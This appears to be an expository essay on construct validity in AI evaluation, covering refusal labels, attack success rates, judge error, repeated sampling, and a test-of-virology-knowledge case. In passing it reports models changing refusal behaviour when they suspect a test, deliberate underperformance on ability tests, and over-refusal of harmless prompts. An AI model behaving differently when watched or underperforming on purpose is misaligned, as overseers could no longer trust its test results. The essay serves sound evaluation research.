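# Construct validity in AI evaluation: telling apart conversational behaviour, output quality and real-world uplift

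## Construct validity and the three things an evaluator can measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores support claims about the attribute the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety, and AI researchers now apply it to evaluations of large language models. An evaluation can measure how a model behaves in conversation, how good its output is, or how much more people achieve with the model than without it. Words like "helpful" and "dangerous" can describe all three, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

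Suppose a novice asks a chatbot how to grow a cell culture, which means keeping living cells multiplying in a dish. One evaluator reads the transcript and records whether the model answered, warned, refused, or asked what kind of cells the novice had. A cell biologist checks whether the protocol in the answer is correct. A trial team recruits a few hundred novices, gives half of them the chatbot and web search and the other half web search alone, and counts how many in each group end up with living cells.

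These findings can differ. The chatbot might answer readily but leave a step out of the protocol. It might also give a flawless protocol that novices cannot carry out or could have found on the web in ten minutes.

The transcript reader measures conversational behaviour, which is what a model does in an exchange, such as refusing, complying, warning, asking or volunteering. The biologist measures output quality, which is how correct, complete and usable the content of a response is for a stated task. The trial team measures uplift, which is how much access to a model changes what people achieve, compared with the tools they would otherwise use.

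| Construct | Unit measured | Question | Evidence needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational behaviour | Exchange | Did the model answer, refuse, warn or ask? | Transcripts from many prompts and a fixed rule for labelling them | Taking a willing answer for a correct one |
| Output quality | Text | Is the protocol correct, complete and usable? | Grading by experts or against a key, for a stated task | Taking a correct text for one that a novice can carry out |
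| Uplift | Person | Do more novices grow living cells with the chatbot than with web search alone? | A comparison, preferably randomised, of people with and without the model | Counting successes with the model and ignoring what people manage without it |

The last row doesn't specify the trial's endpoint, the outcome that counts as success. A team short of laboratory space might ask both groups for a written plan and have the biologist grade the plans. The team would still be comparing people, but it would be measuring text-based uplift, which is a change in written answers or plans. Real-world uplift is a change in results outside the test, which here means results in living cells.

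Researchers disagree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for trials that randomise people to AI access, lists several definitions. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, uses the word for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences in performance between versions of a model. OpenAI's usage belongs in the output-quality row of the table because it doesn't include people's results.

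### What a construct is

In psychology, a construct is an attribute that testers can't observe directly and must infer from measurements. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that the problem of construct validity arises whenever testers accept no single outcome, and no defined set of tasks, as a fully adequate definition of the quality they want to measure. An employer who uses a block-moving test to predict how well people will work does not have this problem, because he only needs the test scores to correlate with work performance.

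Cronbach and Meehl imagine a Test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support a claim about sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation has other possible explanations. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students also sweat at bad marks. Choosing between these explanations requires more evidence. In the example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the others because they count against the ambition explanation.

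Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations among constructs and observations a nomological network, and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in this network. Testers therefore have to spell out their network clearly enough for others to reject it. For example, evidence that an aggressiveness test picks up suppressed hostility supports the test's validity if the researcher counts such hostility as aggressiveness, but undermines it if the researcher means only open assault.

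They also treated validity as a matter of degree and showed that simple arithmetic can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least .40² = 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, .60² = 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent, a wide range but more informative than simply calling the test "valid".

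According to the same paper, a test whose scores rise with coaching is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if pupils' schoolwork improves too, but a poor one if only the scores improve. A developer who trains a model on questions much like those in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) raises the same doubt about the benchmark.

A narrow measurement can still be useful. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish constructs from criteria, which can be measured directly, and call for stronger evidence as the gap between measurement and claim grows. In their example, a model's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. In the cell-culture case, "more novices in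 this trial grew living cells" comes close to simply reporting a criterion. "The chatbot makes novices better biologists" is a claim about a construct, and the trial alone is not enough evidence for it.

### Agreement where it should be, and only there

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the search for rival explanations into two checks. Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same construct that use different methods. The methods must differ because agreement between two nearly identical tests shows only that the result is repeatable. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not merely track some other construct, so a high correlation with a test of a different construct can count against the measure.

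Their classic case is a 1936 study in which R. L. Thorndike examined the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three of its subtests, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. The same subtests correlated with their counterparts in a test of general mental alertness at .31, .48 and .47. Thorndike's data gave almost no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait, or at least that this test measured it.

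Campbell and Fiske explain such failures by arguing that every test combines a trait with a method, and that scores vary with both. A questionnaire on honesty and a questionnaire on courtesy may agree because honest people are courteous, or because some people tick "yes" to everything. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to measure several traits with several methods, which is why their title refers to a matrix.

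AI benchmarks that are meant to measure the same concept can rank models quite differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept their makers named, and compared how they ranked the models. After excluding eight benchmarks for saturation or formatting problems, they found that those for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often agreed poorly with others in the same group, with correlations near or below zero. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ, a bias benchmark that asks about people in ambiguous situations, were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

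Scoring method explained much of the pattern. When Desai and colleagues divided benchmarks into those scored by a language model and all others, sharing this feature strongly predicted that two benchmarks would rank models alike, and sharing a concept no longer did. The distinction between refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) did hold up well. The two were strongly and inversely related, so models that score well on refusal tend to score badly on over-refusal, and combining the two scores into a single "safety" score would partly cancel out the differences between models.

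Desai and colleagues do not treat the weak correlations as proof of bad construction, since a concept such as bias may have several dimensions. A more basic limit for this report is that they used only benchmarks with single-turn tasks and automatic scoring. Their data can therefore show confusion among measures of exchanges and texts, but include nothing on what people achieve.

### From a concept to a score

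Errors can also enter a score before anyone computes a correlation. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), a political science paper, divides measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, the loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word. A researcher selects from these meanings to write a defined concept (the paper calls it "systematized"), builds an instrument from that definition, and uses the instrument to score particular cases. Odd scores can then lead the researcher to repair the instrument or rewrite the definition.

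The scheme separates two complaints that sound alike. Adcock and Collier imagine someone who doubts that Mexico before 2000 deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy. The doubter may think the instrument fails to capture the definition behind it, which is a question of measurement validity. Or the doubter may think the definition leaves out something essential to democracy, such as social equality, a disagreement that improving the instrument would not settle.

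According to Salaudeen and colleagues, other researchers have since applied the scheme to machine learning and criticised evaluators there for conflating the definition with the instrument. The cell-culture chatbot shows why the order matters. The background concept might be "good at helping people grow cells". One person may define this as answering the question when asked, another as giving a correct protocol, and a third as raising the number of novices who succeed. These definitions specify different constructs before anyone has written a prompt or hired a grader, and a better instrument will not remove the difference.

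A clear definition should also specify the estimand, the exact quantity in a population that a measurement aims to estimate. For the transcript reader, the estimand might be the share of all novices' cell-culture questions that the model would answer. For the trial team, it is a comparison between two shares of novices, expressed as a difference or a ratio. The judge, the person, program or model that scores a response, is part of the instrument.

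Red-team evaluation is a structured attempt by people or programs to draw undesirable behaviour or dangerous capability out of a system. It is a way of collecting responses and does not by itself determine which construct is measured. One session can supply transcripts for someone to label and texts for an expert to grade. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of red-team goals that the judge marks as achieved, and its meaning depends on whether the judge was labelling transcripts or grading texts.

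### How often benchmark makers define their target

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and is the largest check on how AI researchers handle these steps. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. In a trial on 50 articles, the model kept eight of the nine that a human reader would have kept, so it probably missed a few relevant papers.

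One reviewer coded each article with a long questionnaire on the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims. A second reviewer then mapped the free answers onto a short list of options, and the first reviewer checked the mapping. By this coding, 78.2 per cent of the articles defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8 per cent were of contested phenomena, which have many competing definitions or no clear one; the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. About 41 per cent of all the articles (.782 × .522) therefore gave a widely agreed definition.

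In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, which describes the review for general readers, Bean, Hafner and colleagues write that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, well above the one in five reported in the review itself. Presumably they don't count some of the contested definitions as "clear", but they do not say so.

A better reason to treat these percentages with caution is that two reviewers, who independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, agreed on whether the phenomenon had a definition only 54 per cent of the time. Two coin tosses would agree 50 per cent of the time. The review also reports agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This score was 0.073 for whether there was a definition and 0.317 for whether the definition was contested, against an average of 0.524 over the whole questionnaire. Either the reviewers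 understood "defined" differently, or many articles are so vague that two experts can disagree about whether they contain a definition. Either explanation would cast doubt on the 78.2 per cent figure, but would give little reason to think better of the benchmarks.

Reviewers judged that the claims in 435 articles stayed within the article's own definition and that those in 18 went beyond it, so most benchmark makers don't seem to overclaim by their own definitions. Only 23 of the benchmarks came with a comparison to results in a more realistic setting, such as comparing scores on medical questions with how well a model supports doctors in practice. Reviewers coded another 119 as realistic in themselves. About half of the articles (53.4 per cent) offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

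The review covers conference papers, so it misses many evaluations that AI companies run and publish themselves. It can also provide little evidence about uplift, however well the terms are defined, because benchmarks score a model's outputs.

### Three constructs, or one called risk

The units in the table are a strong reason to count three constructs. A thousand transcripts typed by one novice are a large sample of exchanges but come from only one person. A protocol's correctness doesn't depend on how many people read it. Uplift is not a property of the model alone. If someone posts an excellent cell-culture tutorial online, the chatbot's uplift falls, even though the chatbot behaves the same way and writes the same protocol.

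Two tests can use different procedures and still measure the same quantity. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, although they measure these by methods that do not overlap. Physicists can do this because theory ties both methods to one quantity on one scale. Nobody has a comparable theory that converts the share of questions answered into the share of novices who end up with living cells.

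Someone concerned about harm may still object that these distinctions are only a matter of classification. The model has to answer, the answer has to be right, and somebody has to act on it successfully. These look like stages of a single construct, risk (or benefit, in the cell-culture case), and on this view the three evaluators are measuring one thing at different points.

The stages do form a causal chain, roughly. But the stages of a chain can vary independently, and a little algebra shows how far. Let *a* be the share of novices whose question the chatbot answers and *q* the share of those answers that are correct. Let *s* be the success rate of novices who get a correct answer, *m* the rate for those who get a wrong one, and *w* the rate with web search alone. Assume that novices whom the chatbot refuses simply fall back on the web. Then

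uplift = *a* × [*q*(*s* − *w*) + (1 − *q*)(*m* − *w*)].

Suppose the chatbot answers everybody and is always right, so that *a* and *q* both equal 1. Uplift is then *s* − *w*, which is zero if novices do equally well with the web alone. Now suppose, with invented figures, that only half the chatbot's answers are correct, and that 40 per cent of novices succeed with a correct answer, 10 per cent with a wrong one and 30 per cent with the web alone. The bracket comes to .05 − .10 = −.05. Access to this chatbot makes novices less successful, and the more willingly it answers, the fewer of them succeed. (Uplift can be negative, although the word suggests improvement, as the guidelines for trials remark.) A developer could also add a filter that blocks every question about biology, which would change conversational behaviour but not the quality of the protocols that the underlying model can write.

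The formula simplifies what novices do. They ask follow-up questions, notice some errors, and combine the chatbot's answers with what they find elsewhere. These behaviours are further reasons why results at one stage may not match results at another.

A weaker form of the objection remains. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by combining five signs that need not correlate. Risk could be a composite of this kind, defined by its parts rather than underlying them. If so, low correlations among the three constructs would not count against it. But a doctor still has to check all five signs, and cannot infer a baby's heart rate from its colour. An evaluator who wants a composite measure of risk likewise has to measure each component, and then justify the rule for combining them.

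By Campbell and Fiske's own standard, the three could in principle turn out not to be distinct. If willing models always gave good answers, and good answers always made people more capable by a corresponding amount, there would be little point in measuring all three. To find out how far they differ in practice, researchers have to measure the same models' effects on people as well as assess their transcripts and texts.

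## How conversational behaviour is scored

A chatbot may answer a novice's question about cell culture once and refuse the same question the next time, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. A claim about conversational behaviour is therefore a claim about how often a model answers, refuses, warns or asks questions, over some range of requests and under stated conditions. These conditions include the wording and language of the request, any standing instructions from the developer, the sampling settings and the earlier turns of the conversation. The statement that a model "refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests" omits nearly all of them.

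In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a system can do (its capabilities) from whether it would do it (its propensities), and concede that the two are sometimes hard to separate. For example, when a model refuses to write a protocol, the transcript looks the same whether it could have written an excellent one or none at all. Conversely, a model that deliberately underperforms on a test of ability will appear to lack that ability.

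Changing the test conditions can greatly change the result. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) trained three Qwen3.5 models on flattering answers, once in the ordinary way and once with a technique meant to limit how much flattery the models learned. They then gave the trained models 296 clearly harmful requests, both plainly and with added social pressure from the user. In the largest model, a selected version trained with the technique refused 26.4 percentage points more of the pressured requests than the ordinarily trained version did. Its advantage on the plain requests was only about a fifth as large, so testing those alone would have shown little difference.

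### Labels and borderline rules

Evaluators usually turn a transcript into a label. The table shows the common labels, using the example of the novice who asks for a cell-culture protocol. The last column gives the score that a comparable response to a harmful request would normally receive.

| Label | What the model does | Usual score if the request were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines, with or without a reason | Refusal |
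| Safe redirection | Gives no protocol but recommends a supervised course | Refusal |
| Partial compliance | Gives some steps, or only general principles | Compliance if the harmful part is concrete enough |
| Full compliance | Gives the whole protocol | Compliance |
| Unprompted addition | Volunteers a warning, or advice that the novice did not request | Often none of its own |

Most studies collapse these labels into two or three. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) put 100 harmful requests to four small open-weight models (which anyone can download) in both English and Somali, and sorted the 800 responses into "refused", "complied" and "unclear". In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, a study of models that detect they are being tested, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) used only refusal and compliance. Both studies count safe redirection as refusal. Like Wang and colleagues, they count a warning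 followed by usable instructions, the best-known borderline case, as compliance.

The rules differ on poor answers. Dahir tells the judge to count any substantive response to the request as compliance, "whether high or low quality", while Wang and colleagues require usable harmful assistance. A vague answer full of mistakes could therefore count as compliance in the first study but not in the second. Under Dahir's rules, a response that declines and then offers general principles counts as compliance only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. Criteria like "usable" and "concrete enough" require grading the content of a response, although the label appears to describe behaviour.

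Neither scheme handles clarifying questions well. Dahir labels a clarifying question "unclear" if the response never becomes an answer or a refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri's grader would presumably label it a refusal, because their definition includes avoiding the request. Neither scheme has a label for unprompted additions, so a model that answers a dangerous question and stops gets the same label as one that also adds further dangerous detail. An evaluator who cares about the difference has to record additions separately.

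The refusal rate also depends on whether unclear responses are included in the denominator. Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the models Dahir tested, refused 25 of the 100 Somali requests, complied with 4 and gave 71 unclear responses. Its refusal rate is 25 per cent of all responses, but 86 per cent of the clear ones (25 of 29). Dahir reports both and uses the first as the headline. Either is defensible, as long as readers know which one is being used.

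Dahir used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, as the judge. It declined to label 34 of the 800 responses, so Dahir labelled those by hand. Dahir then checked 74 of the judge's labels and agreed with all of them. This agreement is limited evidence that the labels are accurate, because Dahir had also translated the prompts and could see the judge's label while checking. Only six of the 74 responses were compliances, and most of the rest were formulaic refusals or obvious gibberish, so the check barely tested the rules for borderline cases.

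### The attack success rate as a measurement

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of a probability, α. This is the chance that the system's response to a goal, drawn from a stated range of goals, meets a stated criterion for success under stated conditions. An evaluator has to specify the goals, the criterion and the conditions before α is defined. Even a precise definition may be a bad one. For example, defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" would be precise but have nothing to do with safety.

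On this account, two rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each rate measures its own quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a drug trial. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, however large the trial. The researchers find that red-team studies make this kind of comparison quite often, and that many papers describe their calculations too vaguely for readers to notice.

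### How a judge's errors distort the rate

Even when the quantities are comparable, the judge can get individual responses wrong. For a single response to each prompt, Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect as

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

E(ASR) is the expected attack success rate, the average an evaluator would get over many repetitions of the test. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that the judge wrongly marks as successes. The first term therefore counts the successes the judge marks correctly, and the second adds the failures it marks as successes.

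In their example, two systems have the same true rate α of 0.5, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each. Yet the expected measured rates are 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second, so a reader would conclude that the first is safer, although the two are equally vulnerable.

The error rates behind this follow from the figures. When α is 0.5, half the responses are real successes and half are failures, so the judge's accuracy is the average of TPR and (1 − FPR). An accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR exceeds FPR by 0.6. The expected rate is the average of TPR and FPR, so the two must add up to 0.92 for the first system and 1.20 for the second. That gives:

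- First system: TPR 0.76 and FPR 0.16, so E(ASR) = 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46.
- Second system: TPR 0.90 and FPR 0.30, so E(ASR) = 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The judge misses more real successes on the first system and counts more failures as successes on the second. Overall accuracy does not show this difference because it combines the two kinds of error.

The distortion gets worse when the true rate is low, as it should be for a well-defended model. If α is 0.01 and the judge has the first pair of error rates, the expected measured rate is 0.0076 + 0.1584, or about 17 per cent, and about 95 per cent of the "successes" are false alarms. With the second pair, the expected measured rate for the same model is about 31 per cent.

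Judges seem to err differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for harm, though they rarely made this mistake on other models. The same study also compared Claude Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge that applied fixed rules gave them success rates of 24 and 40 per cent respectively, while a judge built on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64 and 36 per cent. Under the formula, if a judge has the same TPR and FPR on both models, and TPR is higher than FPR, the model with the higher true rate must also have the higher expected score. So unless the reversal is due to chance, at least one of the two judges had different error rates on the two models.

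An evaluator can correct for this by having people label a sample of responses from each model, estimating TPR and FPR separately for each, and solving for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Both systems in the worked example then come out at 0.5. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately for each model and each method of attack, and say that studies rarely do so. But no correction will help if the human labellers also lack a clear criterion, because there is then no agreed α to recover.

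### One success in many tries

The attack success rate is measured per goal, not per attempt, so it depends on how many attempts a study allows for each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported a rate of 89 per cent for its own attack method and 31 per cent for an older one, on the same model. The test of the older method sampled one response per goal. The test of the paper's own method sampled 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

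If a prompt has a chance *p* of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A response that appears on average once in a hundred tries (*p* = 0.01) therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, of appearing at least once in 392 tries. The two published rates measure different things, so the difference between them is weak evidence of which method works better.

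Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repetition alone succeeds. They gave 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, and counted a goal as achieved if any of 50 sampled responses succeeded, which happened for 83 per cent of the prompts. The researchers who wrote the prompts had reported 31 per cent with one response each, and 88 per cent with the best of 17 attack methods, which also used about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, if repetition alone reaches 83 per cent, a score of 88 per cent in 50 tries is weak evidence that the attack method itself is effective.

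The average success rate for one try isn't enough to predict the rate for many tries. A model that always answers 20 of 100 harmful prompts and never answers the other 80 scores 20 per cent whether it gets one try at each prompt or ten. A model that answers every prompt one time in five also scores 20 per cent for one try, but its chance of answering at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2 models. Under most settings, the rate for single tries stayed near 20 per cent, while the rate for 49 tries rose as the responses became more varied. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, suggests reporting how the chance of success is distributed across prompts, so that readers can work out the rate for any number of tries.

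A single try is a fair model of someone who asks once and gives up, and many tries are a fair model of someone who persists. Counting a success across many tries assumes that the person can recognise it, which is easy if the other 391 responses are refusals but much harder if many of them are confident and wrong.

### Test prompts that breach no policy

A success rate can also mislead when the requests are not harmful. The 160 prompts just mentioned were written for a large comparison of attack methods, ten for each of 16 categories that the usage policies of major AI companies prohibit. Even without any attempt at trickery, between 31 and 52 per cent of the prompts counted as successful attacks, depending on the model, and in some categories the figure was 80 per cent or more.

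Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the prompts would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. One prompt in the adult content category, for example, asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. They give no such count for the other categories, so the share of harmless prompts in the whole set is unknown.

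Many of the borderline prompts begin with "Can you", which leaves it unclear whether they are requests or questions about the model's abilities. Llama 3, another Meta model, answered one of these by saying it could help with a campaign and asking for details. It apparently took the request to be about marketing, since the prompt never mentioned politics. The model refused the one prompt that clearly called for a refusal. Its behaviour on these ten prompts was arguably close to what the policy requires, but a count of answered prompts would make it look unsafe.

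The same problem affects comparisons between categories. Nobody matched the categories for difficulty, so if a model answers more of the prompts about adult content than about crime, it may be weaker on adult content, or the adult-content prompts may be milder. One remedy is to draw the prompts from requests people really send, so that the difference at least describes how the model behaves in use.

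### Models that recognise a test

Test conditions also differ from ordinary use if the model detects that it is being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri studied this in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They chose 55 harmful requests from a public set, picking those that most often led the model to mention a test, and sampled 500 responses to each. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each response as refusal or compliance. It also recorded whether the reasoning mentioned a possible test and, if so, whether the supposed test was of the model's abilities (such as following instructions) or its safety (such as refusing).

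| Mention of a test in the reasoning | Share of responses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Test of abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Test of safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Test of both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| Test of something unspecified | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The remaining 2.4 per cent of responses were too short to grade. Across 52 of the prompts, the model complied 57.3 per cent of the time when it mentioned a test of abilities and 25.2 per cent when it mentioned a test of safety. The gap is 32.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 20.4 to 42.0).

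These figures alone don't show that the mention of a test changes the response. Perhaps the most blatantly harmful requests prompt both a remark about safety testing and a refusal. So Zhuang and Aranguri ran an experiment. For each of 52 prompts they took a response whose reasoning had not mentioned a test, inserted a sentence suggesting one, and let the model continue 50 times. After a sentence about testing its ability to follow complex instructions, it refused 48.8 per cent of the time. After one about testing its ability to refuse, it refused 70.7 per cent of the time. A neutral remark that the user might be testing it gave 58.7 per cent. Of the eleven sentences they tried, ten moved refusal in the expected direction from this neutral figure. (One passage of the paper gives the direction the wrong way round, but the refusal rates are unambiguous.)

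The 21.9-point difference between the two extreme sentences probably overstates the effect. Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge that mentioning the ability to refuse is an obvious nudge to refuse. The plainest pair of sentences, which mention testing "for capabilities" and "for safety", differ by only 5.8 points. The 21.9-point difference also falls to 4.6 points without the 21 prompts that contribute most to it. A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same general pattern. I think the direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain.

 

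The overall refusal rate in the table may overstate how often the model would refuse real users. The model refused in 44.7 per cent of all responses, but in 34.7 per cent of those that did not mention a test. The lower figure would be the rate in use if real users' requests never prompted such a mention and the model otherwise behaved as it did in those responses. This is only an illustration, because Zhuang and Aranguri chose prompts that were unusually likely to make the model mention a test, and a model may register a test without writing anything about it. They limit their causal claim to the contrast between kinds of test and do not extend it to behaviour in deployment.

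Suppressing a model's awareness of testing is not a simple solution. Some developers adjust a model's internal activity during safety tests so that it mentions testing less often. When Zhuang and Aranguri made such adjustments, both the number and the mix of mentions changed. For example, pushing the model towards awareness cut the share of mentions about safety alone from 43.9 to 19.4 per cent and raised the share about abilities alone from 28.9 to 57.0 per cent. A report that awareness fell by half would therefore not show how refusal changed.

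Doubts about whether test results hold in deployment extend beyond this experiment. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged that none had high external validity, meaning none gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the test.

### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

Most studies of attack success treat safety as refusal of harmful requests. Two kinds of response make trouble for this equation.

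A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Dahir gave the same four models 50 harmless prompts in Somali, and Aya-23-8B refused 34 per cent of them. Stanford AIMS Lab describes such refusals as construct-irrelevant variance because they improve the score for a reason unrelated to resisting attacks. The remedy is to include harmless prompts in the test, much as doctors check a diagnostic test on healthy people as well as sick ones.

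The other is compliance that conveys nothing useful. Dahir's judge and hand labels put 30 Somali responses under "complied", but on a closer reading only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all from one model. The other 21 included short assertions, mixtures of languages and badly garbled text. Llama 3's answers to the political prompts were more fluent but similarly unhelpful. Asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, it produced a generic greeting with blanks for the candidate's name and office. The label "complied" is correct for such responses, but it doesn't show that the user got any help.

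Dahir's figures for Aya-23-8B show that a model can refuse fewer harmful requests without complying with more of them. In English the model refused 83 of the harmful requests and complied with 17. In Somali it refused 5, complied with 4 and gave 91 unclear responses. Judged by its refusal rate, the model is far less safe in Somali, but judged by its compliance rate, it is safer. Dahir rejects both readings, and Aya's answers to harmless prompts in Somali support him, since only 2 per cent were helpful. A model that can barely write Somali can neither refuse nor comply reliably, so its tendencies in the language are hard to separate from its lack of ability. Dahir tested small, older models, and a more fluent one might well comply more often.

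Developers can fairly argue that they have to measure behaviour because they control it most directly. They can train a model to refuse or put a filter in front of it, but they cannot decide how skilled its users are or what is already on the web. Their usage policies are also largely promises about behaviour, and checking whether a model keeps to them means reading its responses. A team can also rerun thousands of test prompts after every update, whereas repeating a trial with human participants that often would be impractical.

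This is a good argument for measuring behaviour, though "control" is a slight overstatement. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on flattering answers lowered refusal under pressure by 7.8 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model, although the training was not aimed at refusal. Reducing flattery did not reliably help either. One version of the largest model was 53.5 points less sycophantic than the ordinarily trained version but refused only 1.7 points more of the plain harmful requests. If developers can't predict such side effects, they have more reason to test for them.

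Counting refusals is not enough to measure how much harm a model prevents. The share of people who get an answer, *a*, is only one of the quantities in the simplified formula for uplift, and the others can't be worked out from refusals. *a* also depends on how many times people ask. If a model refuses 99 times in 100, *a* is 0.01 among people who ask once, but about 0.63 among people who ask 100 times, if the attempts are independent.

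## How output quality is judged

A novice who gets past the refusals still needs a good answer. The simplified formula for uplift uses *q* for the share of answers that are correct, but a correct answer can still be useless.

### Five properties of an answer

An answer is correct if what it states is true, complete if it includes everything the task requires, and specific if its details are exact enough to follow. It is usable if a given reader could follow it, and fluent if it reads well. Suppose a novice wants to grow human skin cells. Each of these invented answers does well on one property and badly on another.

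| Answer | Does well on | Does badly on |
|---|---|---|
| "Thaw the cells, feed them, divide them when crowded, and keep everything sterile." | Completeness: it covers the main stages | Specificity |
| "Keep the incubator at 52 °C." | Specificity and fluency | Correctness: the heat would kill the cells |
| "Keep the incubator at 37 °C." | Correctness | Completeness |
| "Passage at 80 per cent confluence." | Specificity | Usability for a novice, who knows neither term |
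| "cells like 37 degree, when liquid go yellow is time for new" | Usability | Fluency |

A vague answer is unlikely to contain errors, so a grader who looks only for errors will prefer it to a detailed protocol with one mistake. Usability depends on the reader as well as the text. A cell biologist could act at once on an answer that a grader calls unusable. The grader is predicting what a novice would do with the answer, and only a trial with novices can test that prediction.

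The list leaves out whether the same information is available elsewhere, because availability affects *w*, the success rate with web search alone, and not the text. A grader who deducts points for easily found information is partly scoring uplift, and may have to give the same text a lower score next year if the information becomes easier to find.

### Answer keys and the Virology Capabilities Test

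When a question has a fixed right answer, a computer can grade responses against a key. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that tests of this kind made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

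The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is one of the hardest tests. It is designed to measure the practical knowledge that virologists use when an experiment goes wrong. Much of this knowledge is tacit, learned in the laboratory and seldom written down. The questions are about troubleshooting laboratory protocols and often include an image. SecureBio tried to avoid any that a web search would answer. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own sub-areas.

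Reported VCT scores don't always cover the same questions. The test is usually described as having 322 questions, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a model called Beam, gives the total as 279. The developer left out the 172 that require images and reports expert accuracy of 21.1 per cent on the rest. The developer warns that Beam's result is therefore not comparable with a score on the whole test.

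A model that scores 44 per cent has doubled the experts' average, but that doesn't make it twice as good a virologist. If most specialists miss a question in their own area, the question may be very hard, or the answer key may reflect the habits of one laboratory. The average alone can't distinguish these explanations. One way to find out is to show the specialists the key and its reasoning, and count how many then accept it.

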